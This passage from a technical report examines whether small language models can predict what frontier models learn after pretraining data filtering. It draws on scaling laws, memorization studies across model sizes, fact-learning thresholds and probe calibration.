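If the slowdown stayed at 30, the filtered frontier model would predict text on the target subject as well as an unfiltered model of 370 billion parameters, which would hardly be ignorant of the subject. Even a slowdown of 7,000 need not remove the knowledge from a frontier model. The unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues trained took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of the amount in the last row, and it scored above 50 percent on the full WMDP-Bio test. The comparison is rough because the subjects and the training texts differ.

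The slowdown grew with size in the experiments, so holding it fixed may be too pessimistic. A little algebra shows how much growth would help. Suppose the unfiltered models' loss on the subject follows a·C^(−α), a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the filtered models' loss follows b·C^(−β). Setting the two losses equal gives

C_U = (a/b)^(1/α) × C_F^(β/α)

s = (b/a)^(1/α) × C_F^(1 − β/α)

Rathi and Radford found that the filtered models' medical loss fell more slowly with compute, so β is smaller than α. The exponent in the second line is then positive, and the slowdown grows with scale. The exponent in the first line is also positive as long as β is above zero, so the matching unfiltered run grows too. Filtering can therefore become more effective relative to an unfiltered model of the same size even while larger filtered models keep getting better at the subject.

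As an invented example, suppose α is 0.10, β is 0.07, and the slowdown is 30 at 4 × 10^20 FLOP. The slowdown then grows as the 0.3 power of compute and reaches about 2,000 for the reference run. The filtered frontier model would match an unfiltered run of 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is far below 1.7 × 10^25 but nearly 19,000 times the run that the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model matched. The remaining knowledge would stop growing only if β fell to zero, meaning that extra compute no longer improved the filtered model's predictions on the subject.

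Two models with equal loss also do not necessarily have equal knowledge. A frontier model predicts medical papers well partly because it is good at English, statistics and general chemistry. At the same medical loss, the filtered frontier model probably holds fewer medical facts than the smaller unfiltered model, though it can do more with the ones it has. For a developer worried about misuse, the first difference reduces the risk and the second increases it, and the slowdown does not separate the two.

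### How far the trend can be trusted

The models in the series span about a 900-fold range of compute. Reaching the reference run from the largest one requires extrapolating over a further factor of 1.3 million. The calculation assumes that the loss falls along a straight line throughout, but every such line must eventually flatten because no text is perfectly predictable. It also assumes that the ratio of tokens to parameters stays near 20, whereas a model with 1.2 trillion parameters trained on 70 trillion tokens would have a ratio of 58.

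The mix of training text also has to stay the same. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, cite several studies in which scaling laws held only while the composition of the pretraining data did not change. Filtered and unfiltered models therefore need separate curves, and neither curve necessarily applies to a frontier developer's private mix. Medicine may also be unusual because it is such a large subject. The document classifier marked 18 percent of FineWeb-Edu as medical, while the strong filter that O'Brien and colleagues used for biological threats deleted about half that share of their documents, mostly by mistake. A model might work out missing details from related background, which is removed along with a large subject but mostly remains when the subject is small.

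Rathi and Radford warn that the slowdown could rise with model size up to some point and then fall. Sufficiently large models might learn a dangerous ability from the few samples that the filter misses, or from a few examples that a user or a search tool supplies. The two researchers call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters to test this.

The warning should be taken seriously because a filter that misses a fixed share of the target text lets through more of it as the training set grows. The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on about 36 billion tokens, while the reference run would use 42 to 70 trillion, so at the same miss rate the frontier model would train on more than a thousand times as many missed tokens. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example. In Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning tests, larger filtered models needed less medical text, relative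 to their pretraining compute, to catch up with unfiltered ones.

Even small models are sensitive to leaks. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish. When just a few Spanish stories escaped the filter, the model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly. Rathi and Radford saw something similar when they deliberately corrupted their classifier's labels for models of up to 521 million parameters. When the error rate was low, a small increase made filtering much less effective, but further increases mattered less and less.

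A developer can lower the miss rate by setting the filter to delete anything doubtful. Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens deleted from 3 to 50 percent and found that, with enough scale, aggressive filtering produced models that were poor at medicine and still reasonable at other subjects, though somewhat worse at everything. Anyone building a series of pairs could vary the filter in the same way to look for an early sign of the turn. If the slowdown grows with size under a strict filter but levels off under a loose one, the missed text is the likely cause.

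### Sizes and measures that can show a difference

All of these trends concern loss. Rathi and Radford also tried testing their smaller models on question benchmarks, but even the unfiltered models scored too low to show whether filtering had any effect. They report exam results only for the 1.8-billion-parameter models, so there is no trend in exam scores to extrapolate. In early experiments, even models of that size did poorly on the medical questions after training on ordinary web text, so Rathi and Radford switched to educational text.

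A filtered model's low score is informative about the filter only if its unfiltered twin has learned the subject. Suppose a developer trains filtered models of 100, 200 and 400 million parameters, and all three score 25 percent on a four-choice test. If their unfiltered twins also score 25 percent, as expected from guessing, the results contain no information about the filter, even though the filtered scores plotted alone would suggest a flat trend that continues at larger sizes. Extrapolation requires several sizes at which the unfiltered twin clearly beats guessing. For specialist questions, this may rule out most of the smaller models in the series.

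An alternative to accuracy is a measure that changes smoothly even when accuracy does not, such as the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained small models that did no better than guessing on two benchmarks of everyday reasoning. Across different training sets, their losses on these benchmarks still rose and fell with a much larger model's.

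*DataDecide* (Magnusson et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion from a larger collection of models, trained on 25 datasets at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. It tested how well small models predict which dataset will produce the better large model. Measures based on the probabilities of the answers could predict more than 80 percent of the comparisons on MMLU and four other benchmarks, using 0.01 percent of the large model's compute. Some benchmarks, such as the social-reasoning test SocialIQA, were hard to predict at any size.

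A regulator will probably still want to know how many questions the frontier model can answer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) predicts a model's loss on a benchmark from its training compute, and then its score from that loss. A developer could do the same for a series of filtered models. The second step would need care, because the relation between loss and score comes from models trained on the subject. A filtered model might assign the right answers a low probability merely because it has rarely seen the words in them, and still choose correctly from a list of options.

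### Whether effects of training data carry across sizes

Most research on this question comes from teams choosing training text for a large model. They want to know whether the best text for a small model is also the best for a large one.

Khaddaj and colleagues got mostly encouraging results when they tested whether the kinds of training data that give small models a low loss do the same for a larger one. They trained models of 40 to 760 million parameters on each of ten kinds of data, six from single sources such as Wikipedia or books and four chosen by selection algorithms, and compared the models' losses on six test sets. The losses of a model with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less compute than the largest, generally correlated highly with the largest model's. (An appendix describes this small model as having 80 million parameters and using 85 times less compute, so the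 exact gap is uncertain.) At about 40 million parameters and 370 times less compute, the correlation was still high on four of the test sets but weaker on SQuAD (questions about a given passage) and TriviaQA (trivia questions).

TriviaQA is the closest of the six to a test of whether a model knows particular facts, so for claims about missing knowledge, a weak correlation there matters more than a strong one on ordinary web text. The ten kinds of data also differed far more than the two halves of a matched pair do. A model trained only on Wikipedia and one trained only on software documentation will differ greatly at any size, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Filtering changes perhaps a tenth of the text, so the resulting differences are smaller and harder to distinguish from noise.

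Khaddaj and colleagues also tested whether small models can be used to estimate how much each training example affects a large model's outputs. Georgiev and colleagues rely on such estimates to predict a control without training it. For image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, estimates from models 1,000 times smaller worked nearly as well as those from the large model itself. But even the best predictions had a rank correlation of only about 0.21 with the actual outputs, on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a method can work about equally well across model sizes and still be inaccurate at every size.

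Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that the learning rate can change which dataset looks better, even when model size is fixed. They trained 125-million-parameter models on a widely used web dataset and on a version with more of its duplicates removed. The original dataset gave the better model at one learning rate, by both loss and benchmark scores, but the version with fewer duplicates did better at a slightly higher rate. A practitioner might reasonably have chosen either rate.

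They explain the reversal with a calculation for a single training step. Write g for the gradient of the training loss, v for the gradient of the loss on the test text, H for the curvature of the test loss, and η for the learning rate. The test loss then changes by approximately

−η (v · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

The first term measures how well the training text moves the model in the direction the test text requires. The second term measures the harm done when a long step overshoots. It grows with the square of the learning rate, so at ordinary rates it can outweigh the first term and reverse the ranking of two datasets.

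Wang and colleagues therefore suggest training the small models with very low learning rates, which make the second term negligible. They compared 23 data recipes, training each large model with settings tuned to its own data. When the small models used standard learning rates (3 × 10^−4, or 10^−3 for one of the three model families), the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75. At rates below 10^−4, it rose above 0.92. They recommend rates of about 10^−5 to 10^−6.

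This remedy suits a team choosing among datasets but would be a poor choice for a control. A model trained at a hundredth of the usual learning rate learns much less from its text, and the rare facts that an evaluator worries about are probably among the first it would miss. Both twins would then do poorly on tests of those facts. Builders of matched pairs need ordinary, well-tuned learning rates, and can guard against the reversal by training the pair at two nearby rates to see whether the gap survives. The tuning also has to hold at every size. Rathi and Radford dropped the training algorithm Muon because it left their models increasingly undertrained as compute grew, which could have distorted the trend for reasons unrelated to filtering.

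Some reversals do come from size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments on how often to repeat a limited body of text. With text derived from Wikipedia, a model of 35 million parameters had a lower loss after 36 repetitions than after 24, but for a model of 80 million, 24 repetitions were better by 0.139 nats. Measuring the small model more precisely would not have revealed this, because the effect of repetition changes between the two sizes. Filtered twins repeat far less text, but the result is one more reason to match the filler carefully.

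In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, the reversal for low-quality text also depended on model size. On a 670-million-token sample of web text, models with 15 million parameters did better with most of the filters than with none, but models with 330 million or more did best on the unfiltered text when trained for long enough. A researcher who had tested only the smallest models would have predicted the wrong sign for the effect of filtering on the larger ones.

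### Why a correct ranking is not enough

Ranking two models shows which does better, but inference A is about how much one of them knows. In the invented marine toxins example above, a small model scored 41 percent after training on the papers and 26 percent without them. Suppose the corresponding frontier models would score 88 and 71 percent. The small pair's scores would put the two training sets in the right order, and across many such training sets the scores of small and large models might correlate perfectly, but the frontier model trained without the papers would still answer most of the questions.

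To support a claim that a filtered frontier model lacks a dangerous capability, the developer has to predict that model's own score, put an upper limit on the prediction error, and show that the predicted score plus this limit is still below the score considered dangerous. Correlations and rankings are not enough, because neither changes if every large model improves by the same amount. A slowdown that grows with model size is also not enough, because it only compares the filtered model with unfiltered ones.

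Predictions of rankings are also imperfect. Magnusson and colleagues found that the order of the datasets at 150 million parameters correctly predicted about 80 percent of comparisons at 1 billion. None of the eight methods they tried for fitting a curve through several sizes predicted better for the same compute, so extra sizes don't guarantee a better forecast. Predicting absence still requires them, because comparing two models at a single size cannot show how fast the filtered model's score rises with size.

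### Predicting one size before training it

A developer can test an extrapolation on a smaller scale by fitting the trend on all sizes but the largest, writing down a prediction for the largest, and only then training that pair. Suppose a developer has pairs at 125 million, 250 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, with slowdowns of 8, 12, 18 and 27. Each doubling in size multiplies the slowdown by 1.5, so the prediction for 2 billion is about 40. Based on the variation between seeds, the developer decides in advance to accept anything between 32 and 50. A result of 41 would support the trend, while 20 would mean that it had reversed, even though the first four points fit it perfectly.

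The developer has to hold out the largest size, because predicting a middle size from its neighbors is easy and does not test what happens beyond the data. A longer jump is a harder test, so the developer might also predict the 2-billion result from the three smallest pairs alone. The developer should fix the prediction before seeing the result, because a straight line, a line that flattens and a line that bends back may all fit four points, and anyone who already knows the fifth can choose the line that passes through it.

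Besides the slowdown, the developer should forecast the filtered model's score on the target questions, the unfiltered model's score on the same questions, and the loss on a neighboring subject that the filter was supposed to spare. Inference A depends on the filtered score. If the unfiltered score is well below its forecast, something is wrong with the training or the test, and a low filtered score at that size means little.

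Such forecasts can succeed across large gaps in compute. König and colleagues cite a team that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with 1,000 times less compute. That forecast covered a single training recipe, and they note that predictions fail more often when the recipe changes, as it does within a filtered pair. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also cautions that scaling laws based on small compute budgets can be noisy and unreliable.

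A successful check shows only that the forecast held over the range of sizes tested. The developer in the example would have tested one doubling of parameters, but getting from 2 billion parameters to the reference run takes ten more. König and colleagues argue that only larger runs, never small-model experiments alone, can establish that a result holds at larger sizes. An ability that first appears at 50 billion parameters would not show up in this series, however accurate the forecast for 2 billion. It therefore makes sense to spend most of the budget on the largest pair, since each further doubling at the top shortens the untested part of the extrapolation. In a compute-optimal series, doubling the parameters quadruples the compute, so all the smaller pairs together add only about a third to the compute of the largest.

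## When a large model knows what a small one did not learn

When a developer has trained a frontier model on all the data, the least expensive evidence of what it retained comes from a small model trained on the same documents. In Inference B, the small model's failure to learn something, such as the flaw in the valve controller, counts as evidence that the frontier model did not learn it either. Researchers can test this inference by training two models of different sizes on the same text and counting what each retained.

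### What small models reveal about a larger one

EleutherAI's Pythia models suit this purpose because they all trained on the same text in the same order. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) compared eight of them, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model the first 32 tokens of each of the 146 million training sequences and let it continue with its most probable token at every step. They counted a sequence as memorized if the next 32 tokens matched the original exactly. The 12-billion-parameter model had memorized 1.62 percent of the sequences, or about 2.4 million.

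They then used the sequences each smaller model had memorized to predict which ones the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, had memorized. Precision is the share of the smaller model's memorized sequences that the largest model had also memorized. Recall is the share of the largest model's memorized sequences that the smaller model had also memorized. For the 70-million-parameter model, precision was 0.956 and recall was 0.197. Nearly everything it had memorized, the largest model had memorized too, but it missed about 1.9 million of the largest model's 2.4 million memorized sequences.

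| Smaller model | Training compute, relative to the 12-billion model | Precision | Recall | Chance that the 12-billion model memorized a sequence this one did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 | 0.80% |
| 160 million | 1.3% | 0.948 | 0.289 | 0.71% |
| 410 million | 3.4% | 0.940 | 0.401 | 0.60% |
| 1.0 billion | 8% | 0.931 | 0.512 | 0.49% |
| 1.4 billion | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 | 0.45% |
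| 2.8 billion | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 | 0.34% |
| 6.9 billion | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 | 0.21% |

The last column shows how much an evaluator learns from a small model's failure. It assumes that the large model memorizes 1 percent of all sequences, a round number in place of the measured 1.62. Write m for that share, P for precision and R for recall. The sequences that only the large model memorized make up m(1 − R) of the total, and the small model memorized mR/P of the total. The chance that the large model memorized a sequence, given that the small one did not, is therefore

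m(1 − R) / (1 − mR/P)

For the 70-million model this is 0.01 × 0.803 / 0.998, or 0.80 percent. The evaluator started at 1 percent, so the small model's failure barely changes the estimate. The same failure in the 6.9-billion model lowers it to 0.21 percent. If the evaluator started instead at the measured share of 1.62 percent, the two results would be 1.31 and 0.34 percent.

An evaluator may have reason to start with a much higher estimate, for instance because the text appears widely on the web. If the estimate starts at 50 percent, a failure by the 70-million-parameter model would lower it to about 45 percent, and a failure by the 6.9-billion-parameter model would lower it to about 17 percent. These figures assume that recall is the same for this text as for the average memorized sequence. Recall could well be higher for text that appears many times, since small models memorize such text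 too.

The 6.9-billion-parameter model was the useful predictor, but it took 58 percent of the 12-billion-parameter model's compute because all the models trained on the same number of tokens. The same share of the reference run's compute would be about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Partly trained copies of the 12-billion-parameter model predicted no better for the compute they used.

Each halving of the smaller model's size lowers recall by roughly 8 to 11 points. The 70-million-parameter model is about 170 times smaller than the largest Pythia model, but a 1-billion-parameter model is 1,200 times smaller than a reference model with 1.2 trillion parameters. If recall kept falling at the same rate, it would be close to zero across that larger gap. It will probably level off before then, but we can't tell from these experiments where.

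Changes to the definition of memorization hardly affect the pattern. When Biderman and colleagues required a match twice as long, recall fell to 0.140 for the smallest model and 0.775 for the 6.9-billion-parameter one. For models trained on text with duplicates removed, recall was 0.218 and 0.807, respectively.

Exact matching adds some noise. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, sampled sequences from the published lists of what each Pythia model had memorized and could not reproduce 10 to 20 percent of them with the same models. Only a small fraction of the tokens differed, which they suspect was due to small numerical differences between computers. A memorized sequence counts as a failure if even one of its 32 tokens is wrong. Some of the 20 percent that the 6.9-billion-parameter model missed may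 therefore be near misses, but noise on this scale cannot explain the 80 percent that the 70-million-parameter model missed.

Small models can also score too low on an exact-match test for the result to mean much. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), exact copying was too rare in a 1-billion-parameter model for a stable comparison with a 3-billion-parameter one, so the paper compares how much of the wording overlapped. An evaluator who relies on a small model should likewise use a graded measure, such as overlap.

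### Predictable averages, unpredictable cases

A later study of the same models, *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024), seems to contradict these results. It found that memorization in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model could be predicted from memorization in the 410-million-parameter one, which is 29 times smaller.

They measured memorization differently. For a group of sequences that the model trained on at about the same time, they calculated how much the log-probability of the text rose between the checkpoint just before that training and a later one. Log-probabilities also rise because the model gets better at English in general, so they subtracted the rise over the same period for text held out of training:

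memorization = (change for the trained text) − (change for the held-out text)

This method estimates what training on the target text added, without training a second model. It assumes that the model's performance on the target text and on held-out text would have improved at the same rate if it had trained on neither. The study used 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones, and averaged the results for each combination of when the model trained on the text and when it was tested. The table of these averages is the model's memorization profile.

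The memorization profile of the 410-million-parameter model correlated well with that of the 12-billion-parameter model. The profiles of the 70-million and 160-million models were less informative, and the 70-million model showed no lasting memorization. Lesci and colleagues note that earlier work found training instabilities in these two models, so the problem may be specific to Pythia.

An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose two batches contain 100 documents each. A small model retains 2 documents from the first batch and 4 from the second, while a large model retains 20 and 40. The averages rise in proportion, so anyone who knows the small model's results can correctly predict that the large model will retain twice as many documents from the second batch. But the small model retains at most 6 of the 60 documents that the large model retains, so its failure to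 retain a particular document is little evidence that the large model failed to retain it too.

An evaluator therefore has to decide whether the concern is a body of text or a single item. A small model may help predict how strongly a frontier model retained 20,000 papers on marine toxins on average, but it is a poor guide to whether the frontier model retained one laboratory procedure from one obscure report.

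Even within a single model, a low average across many books can hide a few that the model memorized almost entirely. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorized most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. Given only the opening words of the Harry Potter novel, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole text.

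The Pythia experiments used whatever text the training set contained, so they mix common, easy passages with rare, difficult ones. The random insertions in the Hubble models of Wei and colleagues avoid this problem. Among the Hubble models trained on 500 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized more than the 1-billion-parameter model on every task at the same number of repetitions, and its memorization became measurable after fewer repetitions.

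One of their comparisons would have misled an evaluator who tested only the small model. They had expected models to memorize passages from popular books more readily, because other web pages discuss those books. The 1-billion-parameter model showed no noticeable difference between popular and unpopular books, but the 8-billion-parameter model reproduced passages from popular books slightly more often.

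*Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports that, among texts that appeared a moderate number of times, larger models were less likely to memorize those with a complex structure, while models with little capacity tended to memorize them. So a small model may memorize different kinds of text from a large model, as well as fewer texts.

Inference B requires predicting, without training the large model, which specific sequences it will memorize. Researchers have not yet found a reliable way to do this. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the work that followed the 2023 study and lists the prediction as an open problem.

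### Facts that a small model never learns

All of this concerns exact wording, but an evaluator usually cares about facts, which a model can state in its own words. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied facts directly in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They wrote biographies of invented people, giving each person a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study and an employer. Every time a biography came up in training, they shuffled its five sentences and picked new wording for each. They mixed the biographies into educational web text and trained models built like Pythia. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it could correctly finish a sentence stating that fact, such as one about a person's birthplace.

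The first experiment kept the biographies' share of the training text fixed and varied the model's size from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain size, then jumped above 60 percent. When biographies made up a larger share, the jump came at a smaller size.

Varying the share of biographies in the training text while keeping model size fixed had the same effect. With 320,000 biographies and 32 billion training tokens, a 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing when biographies made up 25 percent of the text or less, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30 percent. With four times as many biographies, a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy was still near zero at a 30 percent share but reached 80 percent at a 40 percent share. Models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters also showed such jumps.

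When Gu and colleagues kept biographies at 20 percent of the text and trained the small models for much longer, the models still learned almost none of them. The 70-million-parameter model went through each biography about 3,000 times and the 410-million one about 200 times. In a shorter run with biographies at 40 percent of the text, the 70-million model was already learning them after about 400 passes through each. The number of exposures therefore mattered less than how much other text came between them.

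The threshold can be sharp. In another experiment with a 410-million-parameter model, the researchers discarded some biographies but kept the share of the text made up of biographies the same, so the remaining ones appeared more often. When they kept 56 percent of the biographies, accuracy over the whole original set was about 40 percent. When they kept 62.5 percent, it fell back to near zero. An evaluator who tested only the second model would have concluded that models of this size do not learn such facts.

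The effect also occurs with skills. The researchers replaced every document containing the word "slope" in a collection of mathematical web pages with worked examples of calculating the slope between two points. The ability to do the calculation appeared suddenly, both as model size increased and as the collection's share of the training data increased.

The Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens scored higher on some benchmark questions, including factual ones, after a single insertion, so models do not generally need the thousands of exposures these thresholds might suggest. The Hubble models were much larger than 70 million parameters, and their text and tests were also different. The number of exposures a model needs depends on its size, the rest of its training text and how it is tested, so the number is hard to interpret without those details.

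### Why a small model leaves rare facts out

Gu and colleagues attribute the jump to the limit on how much a model can store. In experiments they cite, models can store at most about two bits of knowledge per parameter, and *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) also finds that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, even for data with no structure. Training lowers the average loss over all the text, so an ideally trained model would use each bit of capacity where it lowers that average the most.

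A bit of model capacity used to store a fact saves one bit of loss each time the fact comes up. Its value therefore stays at f, the fact's frequency in the training text, until the model has stored the whole fact. A bit used for ordinary web text is very valuable at first, when the model is learning common words and grammar, but becomes less valuable as the most useful patterns run out.

Suppose that a model with capacity M, spending all of it on web text, reaches a loss of

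L = L₀ + K·M^(−α)

where L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, and K and α are constants. The value of one more bit is then αK·M^(−α−1). As long as this is greater than f, an ideal model spends everything on web text and stores nothing about the fact. Longer training does not help, because more time does not change which use of a bit is worth more.

As models get larger, the value of another bit for web text falls until it equals f. Beyond that size, additional capacity goes to the facts until the model has stored them all. If all the facts are equally frequent, they all become worth storing at the same size, and for this reason the model suddenly learns most of the biographies. (The full calculation includes a small correction for the share of web text.) Setting the two values equal gives the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact:

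f* ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

The biographies' critical share of the training text follows the same rule. If r is that share and p is the frequency of one fact within the biographies, the fact's overall frequency is rp, so

r* ∝ 1 / (p·M^(α+1))

A model ten times larger can therefore learn facts that are more than ten times rarer. To test the formula, Gu and colleagues made 10,000 biographies with very different frequencies and recorded the frequency below which accuracy dropped under 80 percent for each model size. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. The theory had predicted an exponent of 1.283, based on α ≈ 0.283 from the loss on web text. The two exponents are fairly close, given that the theory assumes every model is ideally trained.

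Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, attribute the gap between small and large models to forgetting. They trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two artificial tasks, whose examples appeared at rates from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the tasks when they were rare, and they could also solve examples they had never seen. In a small model, common text and the rare task change the same parameters, so training on common text erases what the model learned from one rare example before the next one arrives. Larger models have more room and retain part of what they learned.

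To isolate the effect of forgetting, Huang and colleagues kept the total number of examples the same but changed their spacing. Models that received 100 examples every 100 batches learned the task less well than models that received one in every batch. Small models could have represented the solution, so their failure came from training on this mix. Huang and colleagues present forgetting as one cause among several, and did not test models above 4 billion parameters or models trained far beyond the usual number of tokens.

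They also argue that no amount of text would let a small model catch up. In the usual formula, loss depends on parameters N and tokens D as

L(N, D) = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

Unlimited text removes the last term but leaves a/N^α. If the small model's a/N^α alone exceeds what a much larger model still has to learn after an ordinary training run, the larger model has learned something that the small one never will. This argument assumes that the formula holds without limit, which the paper itself describes as doubtful. But if the formula is even roughly right, an evaluator cannot make inference B valid by training the small model for longer.

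### Can the threshold itself be extrapolated?

For a threshold that follows a power law, an evaluator could measure it in small models of several sizes and extrapolate to the frontier model's size, instead of comparing the frontier model with one small model.

In the valve controller example, suppose the small model has 1 billion parameters and trained on 60 billion tokens, while the frontier model has 1.2 trillion parameters and trained on 70 trillion tokens. Both sets of training text contain the same thirty forum posts about the flaw. The increase in size lowers the threshold frequency by a factor of about 3,500 with the measured exponent, or 8,900 with the predicted one. But the posts' share of the text is also almost 1,200 times smaller, so the frontier model needs between an eighth and a third as many posts as the small model to learn about the flaw.

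Whether inference B holds then depends on how far the small model was from learning about the flaw. If the small model would have needed 90 posts, the frontier model needs between 12 and 30, so the 30 posts may well be enough. If the small model would have needed 1,000, the frontier model needs at least 130 and probably did not learn about the flaw. The small model fails on 30 posts in both cases, so to tell them apart the evaluator has to train more small models, with more copies of the posts or with invented posts of the same kind, until one learns about the flaw.

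The result depends on an exponent that researchers measured on models far smaller than frontier models. The calculation also uses the number of active parameters, which may understate how much a frontier model stores.

Evidence from larger models gives the idea some support. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and had a program check whether the references existed and had the right details. For 16 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

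quality = σ(a·log P + b·log S + c)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Size and topic together explained 60 percent of the variation across the four model families, and 74 to 94 percent within single families. Recall improved gradually as models grew, with no sudden jump.

The smallest models can distort such a fit. Qwen3-8B scored only 0.054, close to the bottom of the curve. Including it made quality in the Qwen family appear to rise by 0.37 for each tenfold increase in size, compared with 0.22 to 0.24 in the other three families. Smith and colleagues attribute part of this steep slope to quality rising from near the bottom of the curve. An evaluator who extrapolated from models in that range could badly overestimate or underestimate a larger model's quality.

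The gradual curve is compatible with a sharp threshold for each fact. In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025), loss fell smoothly with model size when the frequencies of facts followed a power law, as they roughly do in real text, but not when every fact was equally common. When frequencies vary widely, larger models pass the threshold for one group of facts after another, so the average across facts rises steadily.

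In discussing their own results, Gu and colleagues caution that a jump may not be visible in the overall score, because real collections mix simple facts with complicated material and each kind may have its own threshold. They still expect the threshold to apply to individual pieces of knowledge. A smooth curve for a whole subject therefore does not guarantee that a particular fact will follow it.

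They also checked the power law on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about facts from Wikidata, a public database. They could not count how often each fact appeared in the models' training text, so they used the monthly views of the related Wikipedia page. In three families of open models, larger models could reliably recall less popular facts, and the minimum popularity needed fell with model size roughly along a straight line on logarithmic axes. The slope differed between families, so an evaluator could not simply reuse one measured on another developer's models.

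The evaluator would also have to know how often the fact appears in the frontier model's training text, including every paraphrase. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) treats the chance of recalling a fact as a power function of its frequency, but allows for correct answers about facts with a count of zero. Simple matching may have missed some mentions, or the models may have guessed the answer from related facts. An evaluator who counts too few mentions would place a fact below the frontier model's threshold when it is above it.

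Documents that slip through a filter may be too rare for a small filtered model to learn from, but not for a frontier model. The power law also suggests that the developer could allow for these documents by planting extra copies of invented facts in the small model's training text. For the model sizes in the valve example, the fitted exponents suggest planting three to eight copies for each mention expected to slip into the frontier model's text.

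## Whether a test calibrated on small models works on a large one

Inference C depends on a test that works at both sizes. The evaluator runs it on a small matched pair, picks a threshold between the two results, and checks which side of the threshold the frontier model's result falls on. The test may be a set of questions, a relearning test or a probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity).

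Suppose the test counts the fine-tuning steps a model needs to reach a fixed score. Write X(N) for the steps needed by an exposed model with N parameters, and U(N) for those needed by its never-exposed twin. At the small size n, the evaluator chooses a threshold τ so that

X(n) < τ < U(n)

The threshold works at the frontier size L only if

X(L) < τ < U(L)

The evaluator has just one model of size L and does not know which kind it is, so nobody can check the second line directly.

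### What has to stay the same

The fine-tuning text, the batch size and the target score must be the same for every model. The mix of pretraining text, the number of tokens per parameter and the target data's share of the text must also match. If the developer has tried to suppress the knowledge in the frontier model, the evaluator must treat the small exposed models the same way. The shape of the network also matters a little. Wei and colleagues trained three models of about 1.2 billion parameters with 8, 16 and 32 layers, and the deeper ones memorized slightly more.

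The learning rate for fine-tuning is an exception, because the best rate differs between models. Rathi and Radford tuned the rate separately at each size in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, and the best values ranged from 3 × 10^−4 to 10^−3 with no clear trend. A single rate for all sizes would make some models look slower to relearn than they are.

A frontier model has far more general knowledge than a small one, and most of the ways a threshold set on small models can fail on a large one come from this difference.

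### Probes

Rathi and Radford trained a linear probe on each of their models to tell medical tokens from other tokens. Probes on the filtered models did only slightly worse than those on the unfiltered models. The gap was widest for small models trained with token filtering, and it closed as the models grew. A threshold that separated small twins would therefore classify a large filtered model as exposed to the medical data. Rathi and Radford suspect the task is easy because a model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which it can do without knowing any medicine.

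In models of 61 million parameters, probes had much more trouble with a finer distinction, neurology versus infectious disease, after token filtering than after document filtering or no filtering. Rathi and Radford report this result for only one model size, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

An evaluator would learn more from a probe for individual facts. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones that differed only in the answer, such as which branch of the military a person had served in. With a million labeled examples, the rate at which a probe ranked a false statement above a true one fell from 0.18 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 for one with 72 billion. Guessing would give 0.5.

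The probe also needed fewer labels on larger models. It got halfway from guessing to its best error with 8,200 labels on the smallest model and 240 on the largest. With 1,000 labels, it would get 11 percent of the way on the smallest model and 81 percent on the largest, according to the formula Wu and Wei fitted. A threshold set with 1,000 labels on a pair of small models would therefore mostly reflect the shortage of labels.

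These trends are regular enough to forecast. Fits to three or more of the smaller models in a family predicted the error at the next size to within 0.02 in 72 percent of cases. But each doubling of size lowered the error by 7 to 24 percent, depending on the family. None of the 20 models had a twin trained without the data, so the fits describe at most one of the two curves that a threshold has to lie between.

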